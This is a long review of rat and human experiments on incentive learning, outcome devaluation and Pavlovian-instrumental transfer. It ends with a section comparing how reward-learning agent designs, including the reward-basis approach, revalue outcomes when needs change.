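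In Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment, the lever always came out of the wall together with a sound, so these two cues could also have competed for a link with the salty taste. The rats' nibbling shows that the lever could attract them, but not how much they had learned about the sound. Experimenters could first pair the sound alone with salt, then add the lever. If blocking occurs here, these rats, when newly depleted of salt, should show less interest in the lever than rats trained with both cues from the start.

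For this to work, the error must include more than a difference in current reward. Rats that preferred a compartment with water still learned which one contained salt, since they chose it when they later needed salt. They must have learned which fluid to expect as well as how good it was. An experimenter could test this by training rats to expect one fluid after a tone, then adding a light and switching to a different fluid that they liked equally well. If the error reflected only value, it would be close to zero, and the tone should block learning about the light. If the error also reflected taste, the rats could link the light to the new fluid, and a later need for that fluid could make the light attractive.

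## Whether an outcome must be experienced in the new state before actions change

According to Dickinson and Balleine's theory, a rat must consume an outcome in its new motivational state before it will change an action that earns that outcome. Lopez and Paredes-Olay list experiments that support this for hunger, thirst, warmth and sexual rewards. But in several other experiments, rats changed their actions at once. Of these, the results that are hardest to reconcile with the theory are Robert Rescorla's, published in 1992 and 1994.

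### One illness and no second taste

Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sucrose solution. He then made the rats ill once after one of the outcomes. Without letting them taste it again, he gave them a choice between the lever and the chain in extinction. The rats performed the action that had earned the outcome paired with illness less than the other action. According to the incentive-learning theory, the rats had not yet discovered their aversion, so it should not have affected their choice.

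The single illness matters because repeated illness, as in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, lets rats taste the food again between illnesses. In *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, Rescorla (1996) describes a typical case with 16 rats. Over ten days, he gave them one outcome followed by lithium chloride and, on alternate days, the other outcome without it. By the end, rats with an aversion to pellets left an average of 4.3 out of five. They also cut back on the action that had originally earned the devalued outcome, although both actions had since earned a different carbohydrate for eight days. The experiment shows that knowledge of what an action produces can survive retraining, but not whether rats need to taste the outcome again, because these rats had done so on every cycle after the first.

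Giving the rats a choice between two actions also rules out a general loss of excitement in the chamber as the explanation, because that should have slowed lever pressing and chain pulling alike.

Balleine and colleagues reply that Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel to reach the food. In their own experiments, a single illness immediately reduced panel pushing but not lever pressing. If what matters is how close an action is to the food, then lever pressing in Rescorla's chambers was more like panel pushing in theirs. Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson had found some direct evidence for this in 1995, when they removed the panel and lever pressing then changed directly with hunger.

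The reply is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. Rescorla's rats were hungry and had two actions available, while Balleine and Dickinson's were thirsty and had one lever. A fairer test would compare two actions at different distances from the same food in the same rat.

### Two actions in a row

The 1995 experiment with two actions in sequence, which Dayan later modelled, tested whether rats must experience an outcome in a new state before their actions change. Full rats immediately performed the last action less, but they performed the first action less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. That experience had no further effect on the last action.

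In 2005, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson asked whether illness would have the same effect. They first taught thirsty rats the sequence with water as the reward, so that they could introduce sucrose later in a single session. After an unpredictable interval, the rat had to perform the first action at least once and then the second action to get a drink. Half the rats pressed a lever first and pulled a chain second, and the other half did the opposite. The magazine panels were fixed open. After 15 sessions with water and one with no reward, the rats worked for a 20% sucrose solution for 30 minutes.

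The experimenters then made eight rats ill immediately and another eight ill six hours later. The two groups had worked at similar rates for sucrose, performing each action between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute. In extinction the next day, the rats with an aversion performed the last action less often than the other group did, F(1, 14) = 11.9, but the groups did not differ on the first action, F < 1. The F statistic compares a difference with the variation among the rats, and for groups of this size a value above about 4.6 is statistically reliable.

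With only eight rats in a group, the lack of a difference on the first action is not strong evidence by itself. But the illness affected the two actions to reliably different degrees, F(1, 14) = 5.5.

In the second experiment, all 16 new rats were made ill immediately after the sucrose session. The next day, with the levers and chains removed, half the rats received 30 small deliveries of sucrose in the magazine and the other half received water. In the extinction test, the rats that had tasted sucrose again performed the first action less than the rats given water did, F(1, 14) = 7.0. The groups performed the last action about equally often, F < 1.

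| Illness after the sucrose session | Drink in the chamber before the test | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | None | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Immediate | None | Not reduced | Reduced |
| Immediate | Water | Not reduced | Reduced |
| Immediate | Sucrose | Reduced | Reduced |

The second experiment had no delayed-illness group, so the entries for water and sucrose depend on comparing those two groups and comparing the two actions. The rats given water performed the last action much less than the first. When the sequence earned sucrose again, both groups stopped performing it to the same extent, so tasting sucrose before the test had not simply strengthened the aversion.

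These results are hard to explain if an aversion affects every action for sucrose in the same way. They also show that the first action depended on the value of sucrose, because tasting it was enough to change that action.

The evidence that re-tasting had no effect on the last action is less convincing. Illness had already reduced the last action, so it had less room to fall further. The rats also drank the sucrose in the chamber where they were later tested, and could have learned that its magazine now delivered something unpleasant. That might have discouraged them from starting the sequence, even if the value they placed on sucrose when deciding whether to act had not changed. In the earlier thirst experiments by Lopez and Paredes-Olay, the rats drank the solutions in separate cages in another room, which makes a similar explanation less likely.

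### Changes of need that act at once

Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe an experiment, published by Shipley and Colwill in 1996, in which hungry rats learned one response for pellets and another for sucrose solution. In extinction, when thirsty, the rats preferred the response that had earned sucrose, but when hungry they did not. Drinking sucrose while thirsty before the test did not strengthen this preference. Nearness to food does not obviously explain these results.

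Dickinson and Dawson had shifted rats from hunger to thirst in much the same way and found that only rats that had already drunk sucrose while thirsty preferred the action that earned it. To reconcile the results, Lopez and Paredes-Olay point out that Shipley and Colwill used a weak (8%) sucrose solution and that their rats had water in their home cages. These rats had often drunk water when thirsty and so had learned how good it was in that state. If weak sucrose tasted somewhat like water, they might have valued it highly when thirsty without having drunk it in that state.

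This explanation would also account for why further drinking did not strengthen the preference, since the rats would have had little left to learn. But Lopez and Paredes-Olay proposed it after the result was known, and almost any rat has drunk water when thirsty, so the explanation depends on how similar a particular solution is to water. An experimenter could repeat the study, giving some rats 8% sucrose and others the stronger solution, flavoured with bitter quinine, that Lopez and Paredes-Olay used. If the immediate preference disappeared with the stronger solution, similarity to water would be the likely cause of the preference.

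A shift from thirst to hunger can also change actions immediately. In 1990, Dickinson and Balleine trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose solution or saline. When the rats were later hungry, those that had earned sucrose pressed more in extinction than those that had earned saline. The difference disappeared when the rats were also short of sodium. General hunger cannot explain this difference, because both groups were hungry in both tests.

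Each of these rats had worked for only one fluid, so the chamber could have produced this result by exciting them. But the rats that had earned both fluids in the same chamber while thirsty also favoured the action that had earned sucrose when they were hungry.

Dickinson and Balleine suspected that these rats had already been somewhat hungry during training. To test this, experimenters could give thirsty rats their daily calories in a form they would accept, perhaps through a tube into the stomach. If the rats still favoured the sucrose action when first made hungry, incentive learning would not explain the preference.

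For now, neither experiment clearly refutes the theory, but to explain either result, its defenders must assume that the rats had learned something relevant outside the experiment. If they can always point to such an experience afterwards, the theory becomes very hard to test. Experiments that use new foods and carefully control the animals' histories are more informative.

### How much experience is enough

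Some experiments that appear to show an immediate change give the animal experience of the outcome's new value. In specific satiety, a rat eats one food until it has had enough of it, while other foods remain attractive. The rat tastes the food as its value falls, and experimenters usually test it soon afterwards. If it promptly works less for that food, the result is therefore compatible with incentive learning. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1998 that incentive learning also contributes to the effect of specific satiety.

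When the food is absent from the test, the rat also has to remember its new value. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged the part of the insular cortex that deals with taste. Their hungry rats had learned to press a lever and pull a chain for pellets and a maltodextrin solution. The damage weakened the effect of specific satiety on the rats' actions, but only in extinction, when those actions produced no food. The rats could still learn the actions, and they still responded to a food's lower value when their actions produced it. They apparently had trouble remembering that value when the food was absent.

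A brief taste in the new state may also be too little to outweigh what a rat has learned in its old state. In experiments published in 1995, Dickinson, Balleine and others trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then let some of them eat pellets when full. This experience reduced pressing in full rats after moderate training, but had no effect after more extended training.

A second experiment traced the effect to the greater number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to their greater practice at pressing, which suggests that pressing had not become a habit. In a third, rats ate more pellets while full, and their pressing fell even after extended training. How much experience a rat has had in each state therefore matters, as well as whether it has had any. In Shipley and Colwill's experiment, a longer period of drinking sucrose while thirsty might likewise have had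 an effect.

Tests that shift a rat from hunger to fullness are also hard to interpret when they use only one action. Niv and colleagues point out that pressing could fall because the rat values the food less, because it is less active in general, or because being full makes the test feel unlike training. In the 1995 experiments, full rats pressed somewhat less than hungry ones after extended training, whether or not they had eaten pellets while full. That small reduction does not show that the rats had worked out the new value of pellets without first eating them while full.

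Eating the outcome just before a test does not always change how much an animal responds for it either. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained rats to press a lever for food on an interval schedule for two, eight or 16 days, with ten or 11 rats in each group. They then let the rats eat either the food they had earned or ordinary laboratory food for an hour, and tested their lever pressing for three minutes in extinction. Eating the earned food reduced pressing in the group trained for eight days, but not in the groups trained for two or 16.

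This resembles Dayan's 2001 simulations, in which incentive learning had an effect only in the middle of training. The result after two days is more surprising, because actions are usually thought to depend on their outcomes early in training and to become habits later. That result also differs from Balleine and Dickinson's 1991 finding that, after one training session, thirsty rats pressed less if they had tasted the devalued sucrose. The schedules, needs and methods of devaluation all differed, so there may be no single amount of training at which actions become sensitive to outcomes.

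People's actions can also change when an outcome's value changes. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation*, published in 2025, 58 people made an average of 261 responses for a devalued outcome and 354 for one that had kept its value. Their pleasantness ratings fell from 3.5 to 2.1 for the devalued outcome and did not change for the other. But this does not show whether people must experience the lower value before they respond less. To test this, experimenters would have to change people's need for two familiar foods, let only some of the people taste the foods in the new state, and compare the two groups' choices before anyone earned more of either food.

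### Why nearness to the food might matter

Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference between the first and last actions to Pavlovian learning. A rat that presses a lever and then pulls a chain to get sucrose sees the chain just before the sucrose, so the chain becomes a cue for sucrose and adds some excitement to the pulling. Illness removes this excitement at once, and the rat pulls less. The lever is a weaker cue because the chain overshadows it, so pressing depends mainly on the incentive value of sucrose, which does not change until the rat tastes it again.

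Two other findings make this more credible. Corbit and Balleine reported in 2003 that a separately trained cue for reward sped up only the last action in a sequence, while incentive learning changed only the first. In 2001, Corbit, Muir and Balleine found that damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens removed the effect of Pavlovian cues on actions but left the effect of specific satiety intact, while damage to the core did the reverse.

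The explanation could also account for Rescorla's choice result. His lever and chain each came before a different food, so each could have become a cue for that food. The preference would then not have to depend on the chamber as a whole.

But Balleine had also suggested an explanation in 2001 without a separate Pavlovian process. Because the last action is closest to the sucrose, the rat may link it to the sucrose's most noticeable features, and link the first action to less noticeable ones. A single illness might mainly make the noticeable features unpleasant. When the rat tasted the sucrose again, it would experience all the features together, and the less noticeable ones would become unpleasant too. This would produce the same results in the sequence experiments, although it does not easily explain why Pavlovian cues affect only the last action.

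Delay is another possible reason. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily effects fade when time, distraction or further steps come before the outcome. But in the 2005 experiments, the rats were most likely to perform the last action within about two seconds of the first. If time were the only factor, its effect would have to change sharply over a couple of seconds. It seems more likely that the extra action itself matters, either because it distracts the rat or because the rat treats it as a goal.

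Thrailkill and Bouton's work with sequences gives some support to the idea that an action can be a goal. They found that showing rats only the signal for the second response, with no chance to make it, did not weaken the first response. The rats may therefore have performed the first response to make the second. But this alone would not explain why tasting devalued sucrose, with no lever or chain present, made Balleine's rats perform the first action less. Balleine's rats must also have connected that action with the sucrose.

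Past experience with similar outcomes cannot explain the results of the sequence experiments. Both actions led to the same sucrose or pellets, so whatever the rats had learned elsewhere about sucrose should have applied equally to both. Generalisation from past experience explains immediate effects of hunger and thirst better than it explains the difference between an early and a late action.

Experimenters could combine Rescorla's choice test with the rod suggested for testing Byrnes's theory to separate Pavlovian control from the effects of delay and of needing a further action. Rats would push the rod left for one new food and right for another, so seeing the rod could not favour either direction. Using new foods would reduce the chance of generalisation from earlier meals. One group would receive the food immediately in an open magazine. A second would receive it after a short wait. A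 third would have to push a panel to reach it, and the second group's wait would match the time this took.

The experimenters would make the rats ill once after eating one of the foods, away from the rod, and test them in extinction without letting them taste it again. If an explanation is right, the rats should avoid the direction that earned that food in these cases:

| What comes between the push and the food | Pavlovian cue from the rod | Delay | Need for a further action |
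|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | Avoid that direction | Avoid that direction |
| A short wait | No change | No change | Avoid that direction |
| A panel to push | No change | No change | No change |

As in the test of Byrnes's theory, some rats in every group should taste the food again first, to check that they had learned which direction produced which food. The experimenters would also need to let the rats earn both foods again after the extinction test, to check that the illness had produced an equally strong aversion in each group.

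## Whether a cue's influence on action follows the present need

Balleine and colleagues suggest that when illness or a full stomach makes rats perform the last action in a sequence less, it is because a nearby cue for the food no longer excites them. Pavlovian-instrumental transfer can test this idea more directly, because experimenters train the cue and the action separately and can change the animal's hunger before bringing the two together.

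Whether a cue's influence on action follows the present need depends on whether the transfer is general or specific. In general transfer, the cue also speeds up work for other foods. In specific transfer, it favours the action that earned the same food. Campese and Laurent (2023), in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, add that the cue can then also steer the animal away from actions that earn something else.

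### What the theories predict for a full rat

If a cue's power to excite depends on current need, as the later two-process view and the incentive-salience view both hold, general transfer should weaken as soon as a rat is full, without the rat first having to eat the predicted food in that state. If the cue has only a cached value, it should keep exciting the rat until new experience changes that value. Reinforcement-learning models can accommodate either result. In *Cost Benefit Tonic Phasic*, Niv (2007) uses one such model to separate motivational effects that concern a specific outcome from those that apply to outcomes in general.

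Specific transfer might rest on Pavlov's backward link, from the food's taste and texture to the action. If so, it might not depend on the food's value, and a full rat should still favour the matching lever. But if the cue makes the rat expect the food and the rat then considers whether the food is worth having, specific transfer should disappear once the rat has eaten that food while full.

In Balleine and Ostlund's model, the food's sensory details determine which action the rat selects, and the food's present value determines how readily and vigorously the rat performs it.

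| How the cue affects action | General transfer in a full rat | Specific transfer in a full rat |
|---|---|---|
| It excites the rat according to current need | Weakens at once | Not explained |
| It excites the rat through a cached value | Persists | Not explained |
| It brings sensory details to mind, which call up the action | Not explained | Persists |
| It brings the food to mind, and the rat judges whether to work for it | Not explained | Disappears after the rat eats the food when full |
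| Sensory details select the action, and value sets its vigour | Weakens | Persists, with less pressing |

### Satiety and general transfer

Corbit, Janak and Balleine compared hungry and full rats in 2007. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi, Berman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hungry rats showed both general and specific transfer. The full rats showed no general transfer, but a cue for a food still led them to favour the lever that had earned that food, though much less strongly.

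The full rats may have lost general transfer because they were less hungry, or because they no longer valued the particular food the cue predicted. Lingawi and colleagues tested 24 rats to separate these possibilities. For eight days, the rats heard either clicking or white noise while receiving one kind of pellet. They then learned to press a lever for a second kind. They also heard the other sound without food, so the experimenters could compare the two sounds in the test.

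Just before the test, eight rats had an hour to eat the pellets that the sound had predicted. Another eight ate a third kind of pellet, which had never followed the sound or a lever press, and the remaining eight ate nothing. In the unfed rats, the sound that had predicted pellets increased pressing more than the other sound did, F(1, 7) = 23.8. Neither fed group showed a reliable difference between the sounds.

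The rats that ate the third kind of pellet are the most informative because they had not eaten the predicted pellets since becoming full, so they had no opportunity to learn that those pellets were now worth less. In a later test, the rats ate more of a different pellet than of the one they had just filled up on. This shows that they could tell the pellets apart, which is evidence against the possibility that they had generalised from one dry pellet to another. The result supports the idea that hunger affects a cue's power to excite without any new learning about the food.

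General transfer may have shrunk rather than disappeared, however. The fed rats also pressed much less between sounds, and the experimenters measured transfer by subtracting the rate between sounds from the rate during each sound. Suppose a sound increases any rat's pressing by 50%. A hungry rat might go from eight presses a minute to 12, a gain of four, while a fed rat might go from two to three. An experiment with eight rats in each group could easily miss a gain of one.

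The rats' visits to the magazine are another reason for caution. Both fed groups visited it less than the unfed rats did, but they still visited it more during the food sound than during the other sound, so the food sound had kept some of its influence over behaviour.

Making a food repulsive has a different effect from making the rat full. In Holland's 2004 experiments, general transfer persisted after rats acquired an aversion to the food that the cue predicted. Lingawi and colleagues suggest that an aversion reduces an animal's motivation less than satiety does, since Holland's rats pressed almost as much as usual between cues. Holland's rats were also still hungry. If that mattered, general transfer would depend more on whether the rat needs food than on whether it would eat this particular food. But the broad kind of outcome must still matter, because Balleine's cue for dry pellets reduced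 pressing in thirsty rats.

### A cue for food the rat no longer wants

Lingawi and colleagues tested specific transfer in two more experiments, each with 16 rats. One sound predicted grain pellets and another predicted sucrose solution, and the rats learned to press a different lever for each food. Each rat took one test after eating and another without eating first.

In the first of these experiments, the rats had an hour to eat both foods, which alternated every 15 minutes. They then pressed far less than usual, but during each sound they still pressed more on the lever that had earned the food paired with that sound, F(1, 15) = 8.1. The effect was much larger when the rats had not eaten beforehand, F(1, 15) = 89.6.

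Balleine and Ostlund's model predicts this pattern. Suppose a hungry rat presses the matching lever ten times a minute during a sound and the other lever four times. If fullness cuts all pressing to a third, the rates fall to 3.3 and 1.3. The difference between the levers shrinks from six presses a minute to two, but the proportion of presses on the matching lever stays the same.

In the other experiment, the rats ate only one of the two foods. Between sounds, they pressed that food's lever much less than the other lever, so they knew which lever had earned it and acted on its lower value. But the sound for the food they had just eaten shifted their pressing towards that food's lever, compared with their pressing between sounds. This shift was reliable, F(1, 15) = 8.6, though smaller than the shift produced by the sound for the other food, F(1, 15) = 20.5.

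Balleine and Dickinson's claim that Pavlovian contingencies allow a need to affect behaviour directly therefore needs qualifying, because a need can change how strongly a cue excites an animal without removing the cue's influence over which action the animal chooses. In Balleine's earlier experiments, visits to the magazine followed the rats' hunger, while lever pressing was slower to change. Here, the rats' pressing followed the value of the food when no cue sounded, but the Pavlovian cue still biased them towards pressing for a food they no longer wanted.

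### Three ways to reduce hunger

*Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats* (Sommer, Münster and colleagues, 2022) used a similar task, again with pellets and sucrose solution, and reduced hunger in three ways. First, 23 rats could eat one of the two foods for 40 minutes before a test. In a later comparison, the same rats had free access to laboratory food for 24 hours. Another 23 rats received a drug that blocks the receptor for ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, and 12 of these were also tested with a higher dose.

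The experimenters measured specific transfer by how much more the rats pressed the matching lever than the other lever during a sound. They reported most results as effect sizes from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as large.

| What reduced hunger | Effect size in the comparison test | Effect size with hunger reduced | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes of eating one food | 0.67 | 0.52 | Smaller but still reliable |
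| 24 hours of free laboratory food | 0.58 | 0.62 | No longer reliable |
| Ghrelin blocker, 5 mg/kg | Not given | Not given | No reliable change |
| Ghrelin blocker, 10 mg/kg | 0.63 | 0.47 | No longer reliable |

Sommer and colleagues report that after 24 hours of free food the rats no longer reliably favoured the matching lever, but the effect size they give (0.62) is slightly larger than when the rats' food was restricted. With 23 rats, an effect of that size would be statistically reliable, so the two statements cannot both be correct. The result for the higher drug dose is easier to interpret, because with only 12 rats a moderate effect could remain without being reliable. The evidence that the drug had changed specific transfer was also marginal (p = 0.07).

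The lower dose reduced the rats' appetite. They ate 9.7 g of laboratory food in the hour after the test, compared with 11.4 g without the drug, and visited the magazine less during the sounds. Their lever pressing did not change reliably. A moderate loss of appetite can therefore reduce Pavlovian approach to the magazine while leaving a cue's influence on choice largely unchanged.

The other treatments all reduced pressing overall. Eating pellets even made the rats press less for sucrose, and vice versa. Sommer and colleagues point out that this limits how far specific transfer can explain overeating, since a cue that still guides a full animal's choice may not make the animal work very hard for the food.

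### When filling up on a food removes its cue's effect

Panayi and Killcross (2022) got a different result in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*. Their rats learned to press one lever for lemon-flavoured sucrose solution and another for peppermint-flavoured maltodextrin solution. A different sound predicted each drink, and a third sound predicted grain pellets.

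For an hour before each test, the rats drank as much as they liked of one solution. They then spent ten minutes with the levers before any sound played. By the end, they were pressing the levers for both drinks at similarly low rates, so differences in baseline rate could not distort the measure of transfer.

In the first experiment, 16 rats filled up on one drink and could then choose between the levers. The sound for the other drink led them to favour that drink's lever, as usual. The sound for the drink they had filled up on led them to favour the same lever. Perhaps any sound excited the rats, who then went to the lever for the more attractive drink.

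A second experiment, with 14 rats, avoided this problem by offering only one lever at a time. When the lever was for the drink they had not just filled up on, the rats pressed it most during that drink's sound. When it was for the drink they had filled up on, that drink's sound increased pressing no more than the other sounds did. The sound for the other drink raised pressing on this lever above its resting rate, so the rats were still capable of pressing it more.

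Panayi and Killcross attribute the loss to habituation, the weakening of a response to something an animal meets repeatedly. After an hour of drinking lemon sucrose, the rat responds less to its taste, and a sound that predicted the drink may temporarily fail to bring that taste to mind. Without the taste, the sound cannot direct the rat to the particular lever that earned the drink. On this explanation, a cue can steer the rat toward a food it does not want, provided the cue still evokes that food's distinctive taste.

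Experiments with illness give some support to this explanation. Both illness and satiety make rats show fewer signs of liking a food, and illness also makes them show disgust. Yet specific transfer remains at full strength after illness has given rats an aversion to the food. If a loss of value were enough to remove specific transfer, an aversion should remove it too. However, the two kinds of devaluation may differ in other ways, and Panayi and Killcross did not vary habituation separately from satiety.

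They suggest giving rats an unfamiliar taste immediately after they have filled up on the drink. Such a taste can reverse habituation, so specific transfer should return even though the rats are still full. Alternating foods can also limit habituation. When Lingawi and colleagues gave rats two foods before the test, they switched the foods every 15 minutes, which might explain why specific transfer survived.

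Alternation cannot explain why specific transfer survived when the rats ate only one food for an hour. Panayi and Killcross question whether it did survive, because the sound for that food reduced pressing on the other lever but did not increase pressing on the matching lever above its rate in silence. Campese and Laurent count steering an animal away from a different food as part of specific transfer, but differences in the rates of pressing in silence can also produce this pattern.

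Suppose a rat has eaten one of two foods and then, in silence, presses the lever for that food twice a minute and the lever for the other food six times a minute. If a sound distracts the rat and it presses each lever twice a minute, its rate on the first lever has not changed and its rate on the second has fallen by four. Subtracting the rates in silence makes the sound appear to favour the first lever, although the rat presses both equally often during the sound.

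The criticism applies less well to the results of Sommer and colleagues, whose rats pressed the matching lever more during the sound than in silence, even when they had just eaten the food it earned. Panayi and Killcross also accept that different resting rates probably don't explain the whole disagreement, because the effect reversed in their first experiment.

The choice of foods might explain more of it. Sucrose solution and dry pellets differ in texture as well as taste, so a rat that has habituated to the taste of sucrose could still distinguish them by whether it expects to drink or chew. The flavoured solutions did not differ in this way. If so, an hour of drinking should remove specific transfer between two similar drinks but leave some between a drink and a pellet, even with the same levers and test times for both pairs.

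The rats in Panayi and Killcross's experiments also visited the magazine equally often during the sounds for both drinks, whichever drink they had just filled up on. The other two groups of experimenters found that eating reduced these visits. So even approach to the place where food arrives does not change at once with need in every procedure, though it often does.

### Food cues after a meal

People have taken similar tests before and after eating. Chan (2024), in *Effects of sleep deprivation on food-related Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, analysed results from 75 adults who learned to press one key for a rich snack and another for a plainer one. They also learned which on-screen patterns predicted each snack. Each took the tests after a normal night's sleep and after a night without sleep.

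Before eating, participants made 42% of their presses for the rich snack when the screen showed no pattern and 56% when it showed the snack's pattern. After a meal, the pattern no longer reliably increased the share of presses for that snack. Chan concluded that specific transfer was sensitive to satiation.

But even after the meal, the pattern for the plainer snack reduced the percentage of presses for the rich snack. The effects of the two patterns differed by 0.39 standard deviations before eating and 0.32 after. By this measure, which matches the comparison of two sounds in the rat experiments, eating hardly reduced specific transfer.

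The order of testing makes both results less certain. Everyone took the hungry test first, and neither test delivered snacks immediately, so extinction could have weakened the patterns' effect by the second test. Trials without patterns always came before trials with them, which could also have hidden an increase. Watson and colleagues varied the order of these trials in a 2014 experiment with otherwise similar training, and found a larger cue effect, which remained reliable after people had eaten.

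It is also unclear how much the participants' desire for the snacks had fallen, because Chan did not ask how much they wanted to eat each one. After a normal night's sleep, the meal reduced their average hunger rating from 66 to 10, but their liking for the rich snack only from 69 to 65. It is less striking for a cue to lead a full person to choose a snack they still enjoy than for a sound to lead a rat towards a food it has just been avoiding.

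The experiment provides little evidence about general transfer. The meal reduced key pressing overall, but the patterns for other foods had not raised pressing above its rate without a pattern in the first place. *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* (Degni, Dalbagno and colleagues, 2022) did find general transfer in 38 people who had been asked not to eat for three hours, using a task designed to measure it alone. The effect was equally large whether or not people had previously earned the cue's snack by pressing a key. Repeating this task after a meal would show more clearly whether general transfer depends on hunger in people, as it seems to in rats.

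Cues may have stronger effects in people who have trouble controlling what they eat. *When cues take the wheel* (Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on binge eating and addiction, and notes that people can act on a cue without feeling strong desire. Chan excluded people with symptoms of an eating disorder, so the results cannot show whether satiation protects people with those symptoms from food cues.

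### Separate routes in the brain

In *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, Corbit and Balleine (2005) linked general transfer to the central nucleus of the amygdala and specific transfer to the basolateral part. If only one lesion had produced a selective effect, that kind of transfer might simply have been easier to disrupt, but that explanation is much harder to defend when each lesion disrupted a different kind.

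The nucleus accumbens shows a similar division. In *The General and Outcome-Specific Forms of Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, Corbit and Balleine (2011) found that general transfer depends on its core and specific transfer on its shell. According to a hypothesis described in the review *The amygdala*, the amygdala may have two roles because its basolateral part stores the value of a particular cue, while its central nucleus stores a more general association with something good or bad.

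These regions do not correspond neatly to Pavlovian and instrumental learning because, as *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* notes, the effect of devaluation on actions also depends on the accumbens core.

Drugs that block dopamine also removed general transfer in rats, in experiments reviewed in *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* (Ge and Balleine, 2022). In one of these, the experimenters injected the drug directly into the accumbens core. Other experimenters measured dopamine there while a cue was present and found that larger releases went with faster lever pressing.

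In Wassum and colleagues' 2011 experiments, flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, stopped a cue from speeding up responding but did not prevent incentive learning. Rats that tasted sucrose under the drug while hungrier than before later worked harder for it. Because they were tested without the drug, the result does not show whether they needed dopamine to act on the new value.

An injection that reaches the whole brain also cannot show where dopamine acts. According to Panayi and Killcross, disrupting the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, removes general transfer but spares specific transfer. However, *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* lists dopamine neurons among the requirements for specific transfer too, so dopamine's role may not be limited to general transfer.

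Lesions can show that an animal needs a region for some behaviour, but not what the region does, since damage may interrupt signals that merely pass through it. Damage before training may also prevent the animal from learning about the cue. If temporarily silencing the region during the test changes the behaviour, that is better evidence that the animal needs the region to use what it has learned.

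Ge and Balleine damaged the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region closely connected with the central amygdala, in rats. This weakened general transfer, but the rats still visited the magazine during the food cue and pressed the lever normally when the cue was absent. They had evidently learned what the cue predicted and could still press, so the damage mainly reduced the cue's ability to speed up pressing.

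The animals were hungry throughout most of these experiments, so the results show that the two kinds of transfer depend on different regions, but not where hunger affects them. Sommer and colleagues found that the higher dose of their ghrelin blocker reduced the number of neurons producing Fos in the accumbens core from 88.9 to 38.3 per square millimetre, but did not reliably change the number in the shell. This would fit the idea that hunger acts mainly on general transfer. However, they measured Fos 80 minutes after the drug in rats that were not taking a transfer test, so the drop does not show that hunger changes how the core responds to a food cue.

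## What this means for the design of reward-driven agents

Agents that learn from reward can have the same problem as the rats. A delivery robot may learn its way around a building with a full battery and later run low, or its owner may decide after training that some deliveries matter more than others. What the robot learned about the building is still true, but the value of reaching each place has changed. Some designs let an agent act on that change immediately, while others require it to go through the same events again first.

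### One cue and four designs

Suppose a light comes on just before an agent receives a dose of salt. The dose is worth −1 throughout training, but then the agent's need changes and the dose becomes worth +1. Ignoring discounting, we can work out what the light is worth to different agents when it next comes on.

The simplest agent keeps a single cached value for the light. If each new pairing corrects that value by a tenth of the error, then after *n* pairings:

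value of the light = 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

This gives the light a value of −0.06 after six pairings and +0.04 after seven, so it becomes attractive only after the seventh. Even this estimate assumes the salt arrives whatever the agent does. If the agent has to approach the light to get the salt, it will mostly stay away and rarely find out that salt is now good. An agent that approaches one time in 20, to explore, would need about 140 opportunities to collect seven pairings.

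Another agent stores a separate value for the light in each bodily state. If it has never lacked salt, it has no value for the light in that state. If missing values start at zero, the light is neutral when the agent first lacks salt and slightly attractive after one pairing. The agent can switch between the two values as its need changes, but only after it has learned about the light in both states. A neural network would fill in the missing value by generalising from familiar states, in all of which the light had a negative value.

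An agent can also predict how much salt is coming and multiply that amount by a weight that reflects its present need. If the weight changes from −1 to +1, the light still predicts one dose of salt, but its value also changes from −1 to +1.

A planning agent has a model that predicts salt after the light, and it looks up the value of salt in its reward function. When that function changes, the agent's valuation changes at once.

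| What the agent stores | Value just after the change | After one new pairing | After seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the light | −1 | −0.80 | +0.04 |
| A value for the light in each bodily state | 0 | +0.10 | +0.52 |
| The amount of salt to expect, weighted by need | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| What follows the light, plus a new reward function | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last two agents switch at once only because the example gives them the new value of salt. Rats short of sodium seem to have an innate source for this value. Balleine's rats apparently had no such source for the value of pellets when full, since they first had to eat some in that state. They did not have to press the lever again, though, so they were not simply storing a value for pressing in each bodily state. They behaved more like a planner that has to learn its reward function by consuming each outcome in each state.

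### Predicting each reward separately

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, worked out the design that weights separate predictions by need. They treat reward as a sum of components, such as food and water, and call each component a reward basis. The agent learns to predict each one by ordinary temporal-difference learning, with its own prediction error. It then adds up the predictions:

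value of a situation = sum over all rewards of (present need × predicted amount)

Suppose an agent expects 2 units of food and 1 of water in one room, and 0.5 of food and 3 of water in another. When hungry, it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, so it values the rooms at 2.2 and 1.1. If thirst reverses the weights, the values become 1.4 and 3.1, and the agent prefers the second room without learning anything new.

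If needs stay constant, this agent learns the same values as a standard learner. Its advantage comes from applying the weights when it chooses. As Millidge and colleagues point out, an earlier design also learned about several rewards separately, but multiplied each reward by the agent's need during learning. Under that design, an agent with no need for salt in training would store a salt value of zero, which would not help it when it later ran short of salt.

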